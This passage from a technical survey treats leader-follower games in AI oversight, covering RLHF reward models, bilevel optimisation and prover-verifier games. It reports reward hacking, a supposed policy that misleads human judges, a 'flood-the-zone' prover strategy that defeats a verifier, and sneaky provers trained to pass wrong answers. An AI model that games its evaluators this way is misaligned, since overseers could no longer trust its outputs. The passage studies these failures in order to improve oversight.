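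In a zero-sum game, a slow-learning leader can often do without foresight. When the follower is at a smooth best response, a small change in its strategy has no first-order effect on its own payoff. Because the two payoffs are opposites, the change has no first-order effect on the leader's payoff either, so the leader can ignore it. Foresight matters when the two sides' interests partly overlap, as they usually do between an overseer and a policy.

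### Who leads when people train AI systems

By this account, an overseer that freezes a reward model for a long training run is the leader. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the policy leads instead if developers retrain the reward model to convergence between small policy updates.

Repeated RLHF, as developers often run it, fits neither description well. Both the policy and the reward model train for a long time in each round, so each nearly best-responds to the other's last move and neither is clearly slower. In the one-dimensional example, a weight of 1 leads to an inflation of 2, which leads to a weight of 0.2, and play then stays at the Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the same procedure never converges.

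It may be more useful to ask when each side's payoff is counted. The overseer cares about the policy it eventually deploys, which has already adapted to the last reward model, so the overseer leads, at least in the last round. The policy's gradient includes only rewards from the current reward model, so the policy gets no credit for influencing the next one. Gauthier and colleagues call standard repeated RLHF myopic for this reason. However, developers could add some foresight by accident. If they tried several training recipes over many rounds and kept the one the latest reward model scored highest, they would be selecting partly for influence on reward models.

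The overseer is myopic too if it fits a reward model without predicting how the policy will respond. The algorithm in *PARL*, by Chakraborty and colleagues, takes several policy steps for each reward update, and the reward update includes an estimate of how the trained policy would change in response. PEBBLE, an earlier method, also alternates between policy and reward updates but omits this estimate. On simulated robot tasks such as walking and opening a door, with simulated judges, the *PARL* algorithm needed up to 63% fewer samples than PEBBLE. This is some evidence that predicting the policy's response helps even when the order of play stays the same.

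The value of foresight depends on what the overseer is trying to foresee. In *PARL*'s version of RLHF, an overseer could improve the reward model's predictions, and so its own payoff, by steering the policy towards behaviour that is easy to predict, whether or not that behaviour is good.

Zrnic and colleagues' trial-and-error method doesn't require estimating the policy's response, but it would be infeasible for a large reward model. With a billion parameters, $\sqrt d/T^{1/4}$ falls to 1 only after $10^{18}$ epochs, each a full training run.

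Zrnic and colleagues note that if both sides wanted to lead and could choose their speeds, each might slow down to become the leader, possibly until they stopped interacting. Developers normally control both speeds, so they can choose which side leads, and published methods differ. In STA-RLHF, by Makar-Limanov and colleagues, the policy leads and the reward model follows. In SPAC (self-play with adversarial critic), the policy leads and a critic follows. Other methods put language models in both roles. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, train one policy to answer and another to improve the answer, and Formenti and colleagues use a similar sequence to look for errors in preference models.

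| Work | Leader | Follower | Source of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues, *PARL* | Reward | Policy | Several policy steps per reward update |
| Wang and colleagues, reward shaping | Reward | Policy | A formula for the policy's best response |
| Makar-Limanov and colleagues, STA-RLHF | Policy | Reward model | The way they state the problem |
| SPAC | Policy | Critic | The way its authors state the problem |
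| Gauthier and colleagues | Policy | Reward model | Retraining close to convergence between policy updates |
| Pásztor and colleagues | First answer | Refinement | The follower reads the leader's answer |
| Formenti and colleagues | First answer | Rival answer | The follower reads the leader's answer |

### A first answer and its refinement

In the game that Pásztor and colleagues designed, the leader $\pi$ writes an answer $a$ to a prompt. The follower $\omega$ reads both and writes a refinement $a'$. The leader wants judges to prefer the original, and the follower wants them to prefer the refinement:

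$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(a\succ a')\bigr],$$

with a KL penalty for each player. The follower sees the finished answer, so the leader gains nothing by randomising. In the audit game, randomising helped because the system knew the audit rate but not which tasks the overseer would audit.

The game is meant for preferences that no single score can represent. Suppose 40% of judges rank three answers A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The follower can always pick an answer that beats the leader's, so the leader's best choice is A, which wins 40% of the time, compared with 35% for B and 25% for C. If both chose at once, each could win half the time by randomising, so moving first is a disadvantage here.

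This benefits users who can reject an answer and ask for another. With three equally large groups of judges, successive refinements go round the cycle and reach any user's favourite within three attempts. Three independent draws from the Nash equilibrium would include it only 70% of the time.

Pásztor and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, using a preference model built from human ratings of five attributes, including helpfulness and verbosity. The table shows how often this preference model favoured their method's answers over answers from the original model, from a model trained with ordinary RLHF, and from one trained towards a Nash equilibrium.

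| | Against original model | Against RLHF | Against Nash training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 73% | 61% | 50% |
| Refinement | 80% | 66% | 59% |

Each refinement takes two attempts and each rival answer takes one, but the extra attempt doesn't explain the gain. When the Nash-trained model revised its own answers, the preference model favoured the new version only 49% of the time.

The advantage over Nash training didn't last in larger models. Refinements won 51% of comparisons at 1.5 billion parameters and 49% at 3 billion, while first answers won 38% and 36%. In a separate test on an 8-billion-parameter model, training raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an AI-judged benchmark, from 9% to 35% for first answers and 45% for refinements. Refinements followed instructions less accurately than first answers, scoring 62% on the IFEval benchmark compared with 72%. Training doesn't seem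 to have caused this, since the untrained model's accuracy also fell, from 67% to 60%, when it acted as the follower.

The experiments also varied the follower's speed. In the smallest model, weighting the follower's updates five times as heavily as the leader's raised the follower's win rate against the original model from 78% to 81%, but a weight of ten brought it back to 78%. The leader's win rate fell from 76% to 72% at a weight of five and 71% at ten. The follower read the leader's answer at every setting, so speed affected how well each side learned but not which one led. Because the two roles shared one network, the weight changed the balance between two training goals more than it changed their relative speed.

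At 1.5 billion parameters, equal weights gave the highest scores, about 85% for both roles. But the model had learned to respond to every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details, which scored well on brevity and simplicity. The leader-follower structure didn't prevent this reward hacking because both players were optimizing their scores from the same flawed preference model.

### Searching for disagreement

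Formenti and colleagues trained five preference models on separate data and measured disagreement by the variance $V(a,a')$ of the five models' probabilities that $a$ is better than $a'$. The follower in their game tries to raise this variance with its rival answer, and the leader tries to keep it low:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(a,a')\bigr].$$

Both players again have KL penalties. The follower has to learn faster than the leader so the leader trains against something close to a best response. Training was often unstable in early experiments, so Formenti and colleagues started with equal learning rates and gradually raised the follower's relative to the leader's.

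Disagreement was a moderately good guide to error. The five models' average prediction matched a synthetic judge (a language model) on 92% of pairs in the tenth with the least disagreement and 59% in the tenth with the most. Training the two players raised the share of their pairs above a high-disagreement threshold from 10% to 34%. The share that both exceeded the threshold and reversed the judge's preference rose from 4.4% to 9.6%.

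These figures count errors per pair generated, but an overseer usually pays more for labels than for generated text. About 30% of the trained players' high-disagreement pairs were errors, compared with roughly 44% for the untrained players (about 10% of all their pairs were above the disagreement threshold, and 4.4% were both above it and errors). An overseer with a fixed labelling budget might therefore find more errors by generating many pairs with untrained models and labelling those with the most disagreement. The untrained players also produced more errors overall, 34% against 19%.

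Training the leader seems to make the follower's answers more useful. When Formenti and colleagues kept the leader fixed, the follower was worse at following instructions, perhaps because it had learned to exploit that leader's quirks. They haven't yet retrained the preference models on the errors they found, so nobody knows whether this search would make an evaluator harder to exploit.

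## When gradient learning reaches a leader-follower equilibrium

A player that adapts slowly is in the leader's position, but it gets the leader's payoff only if it accounts for the follower's response. Most machine learning systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes in whatever direction lowers a loss. A leader that learns this way can account for the follower by using a derivative that includes how the follower responds to its changes, but it may still not reach a Stackelberg equilibrium, for several reasons.

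### The leader's total derivative

Suppose the leader chooses a number $x$, the follower chooses $y$, and their costs are

$$f_L=\tfrac12(x-1)^2+xy,\qquad f_F=\tfrac12(y-x)^2.$$

The leader would like $x$ to be 1 but also pays for the product $xy$. The follower only wants to match $x$.

If each player treats the other's choice as fixed, the leader uses the derivative $x-1+y$ and the follower uses $y-x$. Both derivatives are zero at the Nash equilibrium, $x=y=1/2$, where the leader's cost is 0.375.

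The leader could do better, because the follower copies every change in $x$. At $x=1/2$, reducing $x$ slightly has almost no direct effect on the leader's cost, but it also reduces $y$, and each unit of $y$ costs the leader $x$. The total derivative counts both effects:

$$\frac{d}{dx}f_L\bigl(x,r(x)\bigr)=\underbrace{\frac{\partial f_L}{\partial x}}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial f_L}{\partial y}\,r'(x)}_{\text{through the follower}},$$

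where $r(x)$ is the follower's best response.

The leader can find $r'(x)$ without a formula for $r$. At a best response, $\partial f_F/\partial y=0$ whatever $x$ is. Differentiating this equation with respect to $x$ gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 f_F}{\partial x\,\partial y}+\frac{\partial^2 f_F}{\partial y^2}\,r'(x)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r'(x)=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 f_F}{\partial y^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 f_F}{\partial x\,\partial y}.$$

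This step is called implicit differentiation. The term in brackets is the curvature of the follower's cost, and the larger it is, the less the best response moves when $x$ changes. In the example, the curvature is 1 and the mixed derivative is −1, so $r'(x)=1$. The total derivative is then $(x-1+y)+x$, which equals $3x-1$ when $y=x$. It is zero at $x=1/3$, where the leader's cost is 0.333.

When the follower has many parameters, the curvature becomes a matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, and the leader has to invert it.

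### Equilibria that a gradient method can recognise

A derivative describes only small changes, so gradient methods search for local equilibria. Fiez and colleagues define a differential Stackelberg equilibrium as a point where the follower is at a local best response, the leader's total derivative is zero, and the leader's cost function curves upwards when the follower's response is included. A differential Nash equilibrium meets similar conditions, but each player's derivatives are taken with the other player's action held fixed.

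They prove that in zero-sum games every stable differential Nash equilibrium is also a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. The reverse is false. Suppose the leader wants to minimise, and the follower to maximise,

$$f(x,y)=-\tfrac12x^2+2xy-y^2.$$

The origin isn't a Nash equilibrium, because if the follower stayed at $y=0$, the leader could lower its cost by moving $x$ away from 0 in either direction. But the follower's best response is $y=x$, which makes the leader's cost $x^2/2$, so the leader does best at $x=0$.

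Ordinary simultaneous gradient descent also settles at the origin in this game, so the leader reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium without anticipating the follower's response. Other researchers had treated such points as mistakes because they weren't Nash equilibria. Fiez and colleagues show that when each player controls a single number, these points must be Stackelberg equilibria if the follower is at a strict local best response. With more parameters, their proof needs extra conditions, although they found counterexamples hard to generate at random.

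### Two speeds of learning

The total derivative assumes that the follower has already responded. In the algorithm that Fiez and colleagues propose, the follower is still learning, but with larger steps than the leader:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-a_k\left(\frac{df_L}{dx}+\text{noise}\right),\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k-b_k\left(\frac{\partial f_F}{\partial y}+\text{noise}\right),\qquad \frac{a_k}{b_k}\to0.$$

In one test, the leader's step size is $a_k=1/k$ and the follower's is $b_k=1/k^{2/3}$. The follower's step size is therefore 10 times the leader's at step 1,000 and 100 times the leader's at step 1,000,000. Each player's step sizes add up to infinity, so both players can move as far as they need to. The squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, so the noise averages out.

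In the main convergence theorem, the two learners converge with probability one under four substantial conditions. The derivatives must change smoothly, and the players' choices must stay within bounds. For every $x$, the follower's gradient descent must lead to the same response from any starting point. The leader's gradient descent would also have to settle at a single point if the follower always responded perfectly. A local version requires the last two conditions only near an equilibrium, but the players must start near it.

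The fourth condition assumes much of what one would like to prove. The theorem adds that the follower's lag and the noise don't prevent convergence that would have happened without them. In zero-sum games, the resting point is always a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues warn that in other games the same updates can settle at points that aren't Stackelberg equilibria, or cycle without settling.

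Their simplest test was a market like von Stackelberg's, with production costs and noisy gradients. The two-speed algorithm found the Stackelberg equilibrium, while ordinary gradient learning found the Nash equilibrium. By the model's formulas, the leader earns 1,058 at the Stackelberg equilibrium and 940 at the Nash equilibrium. Another game, in which two players choose positions on a circle, had two equilibria of each kind, and the starting positions determined which one the players reached.

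### Circling and divergence

Suppose the leader's cost is $xy$ and the follower's is $-xy$, so that the only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both take gradient steps of size $h$ at the same time, the new positions are $x-hy$ and $y+hx$, and

$$(x-hy)^2+(y+hx)^2=(1+h^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $1+h^2$. With $h=0.1$, the distance doubles about every 140 steps. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but can't reverse it, because each player always reacts to a position the other is leaving.

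The total derivative doesn't exist in this game because the follower's cost is linear in $y$, so its second derivative is zero and can't be inverted. Adding a small term $\eta y^2/2$ to the follower's cost fixes this. Players who follow ordinary gradients then converge only if $h$ is smaller than $\eta$. When both are 0.1, these players go round the same ellipse forever, while a leader that uses the total derivative gets about 2% closer to equilibrium with each step.

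Fiez and colleagues saw the same contrast in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator to produce realistic data and a discriminator to tell its output from real data. They made the generator the leader. They trained a small GAN to learn the spread and correlations of some data, with a similar penalty added for the discriminator. Training with ordinary gradients cycled, while training with the total derivative converged in fewer iterations.

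The proposed explanation applies to zero-sum games. Near an equilibrium, the leader's total derivative hardly depends on the follower's current position, so the leader stops reacting to the follower's moves and the circling disappears. The theory doesn't fully cover the small GAN, because the extra cost meant it wasn't quite zero-sum.

In a larger GAN, trained to imitate a ring of eight clusters of points, training with ordinary gradients cycled and performed badly until the learning rates had shrunk enough to damp the cycling. Training with the total derivative quickly produced a close match to the data. It settled at what looked like a Stackelberg equilibrium that wasn't a Nash equilibrium, and the generator worked well there.

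The leader and follower didn't need to learn at very different speeds in these experiments. In the small GAN, both learning rates started at 0.015, and on the published schedule the leader's would still be 37% of the follower's after 100,000 steps. The largest experiment, on images of handwritten digits, is weaker evidence for the total derivative. To stabilise the inverse, Fiez and colleagues added a regularisation parameter of 5,000 to the follower's curvatures, which would make the indirect effect tiny unless the curvatures were also in the thousands. They showed that the method could produce realistic digits but didn't report a comparison with ordinary gradients on this task.

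### When the follower's response has no useful derivative

If the follower has several best responses to some $x$, then $r(x)$ isn't a single point and may jump. In the audit game, it jumps at an audit rate of 0.2, where the system switches between cheating and complying. The system's response is constant on either side of the jump, so $r'$ is zero there and the total derivative includes only the direct effect.

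Suppose the overseer adjusts its audit rate by 0.01 times this derivative, and the system best-responds each round. While the system complies, audits lower the overseer's payoff and a slightly lower rate looks harmless, so the overseer reduces the rate by 0.01 each round. When the rate falls below 0.2, the system cheats, the derivative becomes 9, and the overseer raises the rate by 0.09. The system then complies again, and the overseer resumes reducing the rate. The system cheats in one round out of ten, exactly as often as in the Nash equilibrium, and the overseer's average payoff is about −1, as it is in that equilibrium. The overseer therefore gains nothing from leading, even though it moves first in every round and uses the correct derivative.

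A KL penalty smooths the jump, so the derivative partly reflects it before the overseer reaches it. Several methods for bilevel reinforcement learning, in which the follower's problem is itself a reinforcement learning problem, add a similar term that rewards randomness in the policy.

The follower's problem may also have the wrong shape. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, and picks the better one with probability $\sigma=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is its only parameter. Its average reward is $\sigma$, and the curvature of that reward is

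$$\sigma(1-\sigma)(1-2\sigma).$$

The curvature is positive when the policy usually picks the worse answer, zero when it picks each answer half the time, and negative when it usually picks the better one. At the zero point, implicit differentiation would require dividing by zero. Without a penalty, the policy also has no finite optimum, because increasing $\theta$ always raises the reward slightly.

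A follower can also get stuck in a local optimum, in which case the derivative describes how that optimum moves rather than how the best response moves. With the cost $(y^2-1)^2/4-xy$, a follower that starts near $y=-1$ stays in the local minimum there until $x$ rises past 0.385, then jumps to about $y=1.15$. The minimum at positive $y$ has the lower cost as soon as $x$ passes 0.

Even a well-behaved follower may stop before it has fully responded. Some algorithms anticipate only a fixed number of follower steps. One of them, LOLA, anticipates a single step, and Fiez and colleagues point out that its resting points need not be either Nash or Stackelberg equilibria. In the example at the start of this section, with follower steps of size 0.1, the leader ends up here:

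| Follower steps the leader anticipates | Leader's $x$ | Leader's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.364 |
| 10 | 0.377 | 0.336 |
| 50 | 0.334 | 0.333 |

Most of the benefit comes within ten steps here, but a follower whose cost is nearly flat in some directions would need many more.

Another obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has $10^{18}$ entries for a policy with a billion parameters. Algorithms can avoid storing it by computing only its products with vectors, but every leader update then needs many such products.

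### From inverse Hessians to penalties

In the *PARL* algorithm, Chakraborty and colleagues run $K$ steps of policy training for each reward update, then use the inverse Hessian to calculate the total derivative as if the policy had finished training. They prove that the error in the policy's parameters shrinks geometrically with $K$. If $K$ grows suitably during training, the leader's squared total derivative, averaged over $T$ reward updates, falls in proportion to $1/T$. The leader is therefore guaranteed to approach a point where small changes don't help, though that point may not be a good one.

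The proof requires the curvature of the policy's objective to stay away from zero. The two-answer policy above breaks this condition at the halfway point, although it uses one of the most common ways to parameterise a policy. The proof also assumes exact averages instead of estimates from samples.

A separate problem is that the formula Chakraborty and colleagues print for the follower's Hessian omits a term involving products of the first derivatives of the log-probabilities. For the two-answer policy at the halfway point, the formula gives −0.125, but the true curvature is 0. If they used this formula in their robot experiments, the gains there came from an approximation to the total derivative.

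*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* avoids second derivatives by changing the problem. The leader chooses both $x$ and $y$, but pays a penalty if $y$ is worse for the follower than its best response:

$$\min_{x,y}\;f_L(x,y)+\lambda\Bigl[f_F(x,y)-\min_{y'}f_F(x,y')\Bigr].$$

In the earlier example, the bracket equals $(y-x)^2/2$. With $\lambda=10$, the solution is $x=0.345$ and $y=0.310$, so the follower falls slightly short of its best response, which benefits the leader. With $\lambda=100$, the solution is $x=0.334$ and $y=0.331$, which is close to the true equilibrium. A larger $\lambda$ gives a more accurate answer, but the number of iterations grows roughly in proportion to $\lambda$. The algorithm also has to find a nearly optimal follower policy at every step to compute the penalty.

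The paper proves that the penalty method converges to a stationary point of the penalised problem, where further gradient steps would not change the solution, if the objectives are smooth and the follower's problem includes a regularisation term like the KL penalty. In ten randomly generated games with 100 states, the leader earned more with this method than when both players ignored each other's responses. In tests on three Atari games, using a reward model trained on comparisons, the method scored higher than an earlier RLHF method on two. On the third, the final scores were similar, but the earlier method was less stable.

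### A follower with an unknown reward

All these methods require the leader to know the follower's reward. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) considers a leader that sees only what the follower does. Inverse reinforcement learning is the natural way to infer the reward from this behaviour, but many different rewards explain the same behaviour.

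Suppose a follower can take an action that leads to a room with probability 0.5. The follower might value reaching the room at 1, or it might value the action itself at 0.5 and the room at 0. The action is worth 0.5 on average in both cases, so the follower makes the same choices. But if the leader raises the probability to 0.8, the action becomes worth 0.8 in the first case and stays at 0.5 in the second. A leader that has inferred the wrong reward will therefore get the wrong total derivative, even if it predicts the follower's present behaviour perfectly.

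The example also suggests a solution. Whenever the leader updates its strategy, it changes the follower's circumstances, and each new response rules out some of the explanations. Kusaka and colleagues prove that combining estimates from enough different circumstances recovers the true reward, up to a constant that doesn't affect the derivative. The proof assumes that the follower always responds optimally and that its reward is a weighted sum of known features.

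Their main test was a simulated building with eight zones. The leader chose the insulation and airflow, and the follower controlled the heating and cooling. A version of the method that inferred the reward only once produced gradients of around $10^7$ and performed badly. The full method kept them near 10 and outperformed a leader given the true reward, whose gradients reached about 1,000. The full method smooths the inferred reward, which seems to have kept it out of a local optimum where the leader with the true reward got stuck. Kusaka and colleagues don't attribute the result to better estimates. When they gave the leader with the true reward other learning rates, clipped its gradients or rescaled the indirect term, it still performed worse than the full method.

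In a smaller test, the leader earned points when the follower moved to a certain state. The leader could also force the follower to keep returning there, which reduced the follower's reward. A leader that ignored the follower's response always used force, and the follower learned to avoid the state. Leaders that accounted for the response, whether they knew the follower's reward or inferred it, learned not to use force and earned far more.

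An overseer that trains a policy already knows the reward it set. Inferring a reward would be more useful if the policy had come to pursue something else. But that policy may not respond optimally to any fixed reward, and nobody has a list of features that covers everything a language model might pursue. Kusaka and colleagues tested the method on some imperfect followers, though their theory doesn't cover such followers. The method also requires a simulator or a model of the follower's environment.

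### Several followers and poor local optima

Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, study a leader that pays several independent followers to change their behaviour. Their algorithm uses only first derivatives and allows each follower to have several best responses. It searches for a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which followers break ties in the leader's favour. Wei and colleagues leave the weak version to future work.

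One of their examples shows why following the gradient may not be enough. A leader wants two followers to switch to a different behaviour. The first will switch for a payment of 1, and the second for a payment of 2. The leader gains 5 if only one switches and 6 if both do.

| Payments to the two followers | Leader's gain minus payments |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 4 |
| 0 and 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 |

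All four rows are stationary points. If the leader starts at the first row, a small payment costs it money without changing anyone's behaviour, so a leader that follows the gradient will pay nothing and gain nothing, though it could have gained 4.

Wei and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches a stationary point. With a fixed step size, the bound on the remaining error doesn't shrink to zero. Choosing the step size to suit the length of the run makes the bound fall as $K^{-1/4}$ over $K$ iterations, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many iterations.

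The algorithm was tested on two simulated robots moving around a grid. Each robot earned 10 for reaching its highest-reward goal and 8 for reaching either of two other goals. The leader's objective was to get both robots to go to those other goals. Every run started with payments of 2 to each robot, but the initial policies varied between runs.

| Initial policies | Final payments | Leader's final objective |
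|---|---|---|
| Robots' best responses to the initial payments | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.07 |
| Policies that suit the leader | 3.23 and 4.36 | 8.94 |
| One robot likely to do what the leader wants | 3.23 and 0.51 | 1.75 |

In every run the robots ended up very close to best responses, as the theorem guarantees. In the first run, each payment was too small to make up the difference of 2 between the goals, so the leader got almost nothing for its payments. The leader did well only when the algorithm started from the behaviour it wanted. A designer working in simulation can choose such a starting point, but an overseer who adjusts rewards for a system already in training is in a situation closer to the first row's.

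### Solving the game that someone wrote down

Every guarantee in this section concerns the costs in the stated game. If those costs are wrong, a better algorithm can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose the leader in the first example overestimated the weight on the product $xy$, and its true cost is $\tfrac12(x-1)^2+\tfrac14xy$. Its true cost is 0.188 at the stated game's Nash equilibrium and 0.25 at its Stackelberg equilibrium, so the leader does worse by correctly anticipating the follower.

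RLHF could also reach an equilibrium in which the policy misleads human judges and the reward model predicts their misled judgments, since the leader in *PARL* is scored on predicting people's comparisons. Neither model could improve its score by changing, and the outcome would not count as a failure under any convergence theorem.

Chakraborty and colleagues checked for reward hacking by watching what a trained robot did. After 500,000 steps their robot opened the door, while one trained with PEBBLE got stuck. But their simulated judges based their preferences on the true reward, with some deliberate mistakes added, and the preferences in the Atari tests came directly from the game's score. These experiments show that the algorithms can learn efficiently from judges who mostly know what is good, but they don't test what happens when a policy can win approval without doing what the judges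 wanted.

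## Order of play between a prover and its verifier

Prover-verifier games address the problem that a policy can win approval without deserving it. A powerful but untrusted model, the prover, argues for an answer, and a weaker but trusted evaluator, the verifier, decides whether to accept it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced these games and compared the orders in which the two sides can move. In most orders, each side's strategy can be the best response to the other's even though the verifier checks nothing.

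The idea comes from complexity theory, where some solutions are much easier to check than to find. Finding a factor of a large number can take enormous work, but checking a proposed factor takes a single division. A prover can therefore show that a number isn't prime by sending a factor.

A verifier is complete if every true claim has some message that convinces it, and sound if no message convinces it of a false claim. A verifier that accepts everything has only the first property, and one that rejects everything has only the second. In a working protocol, the verifier has both properties and the prover sends a convincing message for every true claim.

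The verifier's payoff depends on being right, while the prover's depends only on hearing "yes". If $v$ is the probability that the verifier gives to a claim, and $y$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, their losses are

$$L_V=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[y\log v+(1-y)\log(1-v)\bigr],\qquad L_P=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log v\bigr].$$

The prover's and verifier's interests align when the claim is true and conflict when it is false. The game is therefore not zero-sum, and the order of play can help or hurt the verifier.

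### Eight orders of play

Anil and colleagues vary which player chooses its strategy first and when the players learn the problem. A strategy here is a rule for handling any problem, such as the weights of a trained network.

| Order of events | Is a working protocol an equilibrium? | Does every equilibrium give a working protocol? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | None |
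| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both at once, then problem | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | Uninformative messages |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, then both at once | No | No | Trivial verifier |

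In the last four orders, the verifier knows the problem and its answer before choosing a strategy. It can ignore the prover and adopt the rule "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right. A verifier that did check would also have zero loss, so the "No" in the second column is debatable for these orders. But the verifier gains nothing by checking, and an overseer who already knew every answer wouldn't need a prover.

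A prover that commits first can defeat the verifier in a different way. Suppose half of all claims are true. The prover can send a proof if the claim is true, a disproof if it is false, or a blank message in either case. The verifier sees only the message and must assign probabilities between about 8% and 92%, to keep the logarithms finite. If the prover commits to proving every true claim, the verifier takes any other message as a sign that the claim is false, and the prover's average loss is 1.29. If the prover commits to sending only blanks, the verifier can do no better than assign 50%, and the prover's loss falls to 0.69. Anil and colleagues call this strategy "flood-the-zone", after a disinformation tactic.

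This failure depends on the shape of the prover's loss. An accurate verifier's probabilities average 50% no matter how much the prover reveals, and the logarithm in the loss penalises any spread around that average. If the loss depended only on the average probability, the prover would do equally well by sending proofs or blank messages.

When the prover and verifier choose at the same time, a working protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so is an outcome in which the prover sends only blank messages and the verifier ignores every message. The verifier has no reason to learn what a proof looks like if it never receives one, and the prover has no reason to send a proof that will be ignored.

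### Why the verifier should commit first

A verifier can avoid this trap by committing to what it will accept as proof before the prover moves. This assumes that the verifier can choose a rule $v^*$ that is complete and sound.

Suppose the verifier commits to $v^*$. The prover's best response is to send a convincing message when the claim is true, and no message can convince the verifier when it is false. The verifier is therefore always right and its loss is zero, the lowest possible, so committing to $v^*$ is an equilibrium.

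Any other equilibrium must also give the verifier zero loss, since the verifier could otherwise do better by switching to $v^*$. If the verifier's rule in such an equilibrium were unsound, some message would make it assign a positive probability to a false claim. The prover's best response would be to send that message or a more convincing one, so the verifier's loss would be positive, a contradiction. If the rule were incomplete, some true claim would have no fully convincing message, and the loss would again be positive. So every equilibrium gives a working protocol.

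Because the loss uses a logarithm, a verifier that gives false claims a probability of exactly zero creates a problem. A prover that chooses its strategy before seeing the problem instance then has an infinite average loss whatever it does, so it has no strict incentive to prove true claims. Keeping the verifier's probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1 restores that incentive.

The proof also assumes that a perfect rule exists. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) argue that the guarantee no longer holds once some error is unavoidable. They call a protocol valid if its worst error rates on true claims and on false claims add up to less than 1, which random guessing cannot achieve.

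A verifier that maximises its average accuracy may reject a valid protocol. Suppose 99% of claims are true, and the best available check wrongly rejects 20% of true claims and wrongly accepts 30% of false ones, whatever the prover sends. Using the check gives the right answer about 80% of the time, while accepting everything gives it 99% of the time. The verifier therefore commits to accepting everything, including every false claim. (Hammond and Adam-Day's own counterexample is more elaborate. Half of it doesn't work as printed, because the prover's strategy in the supposed equilibrium isn't a best response.)

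Having the verifier minimise the sum of its two worst error rates restores the guarantee. The sum is 1 if the verifier accepts everything and 0.5 if it uses the check, so it now does better by using the check. But the worst error over all possible claims can't be measured from a finite set of examples, and ordinary training minimises average error.

### A prover that ignores its own influence

Anil and colleagues also studied gradient learning in the game with proofs, disproofs and blanks, which they call the binary erasure channel. Suppose the prover currently sends a proof for half of true claims, a disproof for half of false ones, and blanks for the rest. A verifier that adapts quickly assigns a 92% probability that the claim is true after a proof, 8% after a disproof and 50% after a blank.

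Let $a$ be the share of true claims that the prover proves. Increasing $a$ changes the prover's average loss in two ways:

$$\frac{dL_P}{da}=\underbrace{-0.303}_{\text{proofs replace blanks}}\;+\;\underbrace{0.417}_{\text{blanks look more suspicious}}=0.114.$$

A prover that treats the verifier as fixed counts only the first effect, so it sends more proofs. Anil and colleagues show that this prover ends up proving every true claim, and that the verifier learns to accept only proofs. If the prover counts both effects, it sends fewer proofs and eventually only blanks.

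The short-sighted prover raises its own loss from 0.99 to 1.29, whereas a prover with foresight reduces its loss to 0.69. In the proof for the short-sighted prover, the verifier learns much faster than the prover, which makes the prover the leader. Oversight works here because the prover doesn't exploit that position. A training method that added the second effect, the steering term, to the prover's gradient would destroy the protocol.

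### Attacking a frozen verifier

A verifier can reach high accuracy in training without checking anything, if it learns to recognise a "tell", a quirk of the prover's messages that differs between true and false claims. Anil and colleagues therefore froze each trained verifier and attacked it in two ways, by training the prover further and by optimising the messages directly to make the verifier accept the claim. Freezing the verifier makes it a committed leader, and the attacks approximate the follower's best response.

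They ran this test on two tasks, the erasure channel with 16 possible messages and FindThePlus. In FindThePlus, a 10-by-10 image contains a small plus in one of two colours, and the prover always argues for the same colour. The verifier can look at only part of the image and relies on the prover to tell it where to look. The prover learned to send the plus's location when the plus was the colour it argued for, and the location of the most convincing patch when it wasn't.

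The frozen verifiers accepted every true claim in both tasks. They also rejected every false claim, except in FindThePlus with directly optimised messages, where they rejected 99%. Verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers rejected no false claims. The tables label these figures "precision", but the captions call them specificity, the share of false claims rejected. Specificity fits the numbers better, because a verifier that accepted everything would have a precision of 50%, not 0%, when half the claims are true.

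The FindThePlus result comes from the best of four training runs, at the checkpoint where the verifier best withstood the optimised messages. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. Even where an attack failed, a longer search might find false messages that convince the verifier.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They used grade-school maths problems, which leading models now solve easily. They first trained a model by rewarding only correct answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

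In the game, the prover writes a full solution, and a smaller model, the verifier, predicts whether the answer is correct. The prover is a single network, and a prompt tells it to be either helpful or sneaky. Its task in both roles is to convince the verifier, with correct solutions when it is helpful and incorrect ones when it is sneaky.

Each round starts by training a new verifier on solutions from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. A new prover then trains against this verifier through reinforcement learning, while the verifier's weights stay fixed. Only the collected solutions carry over to the next round.

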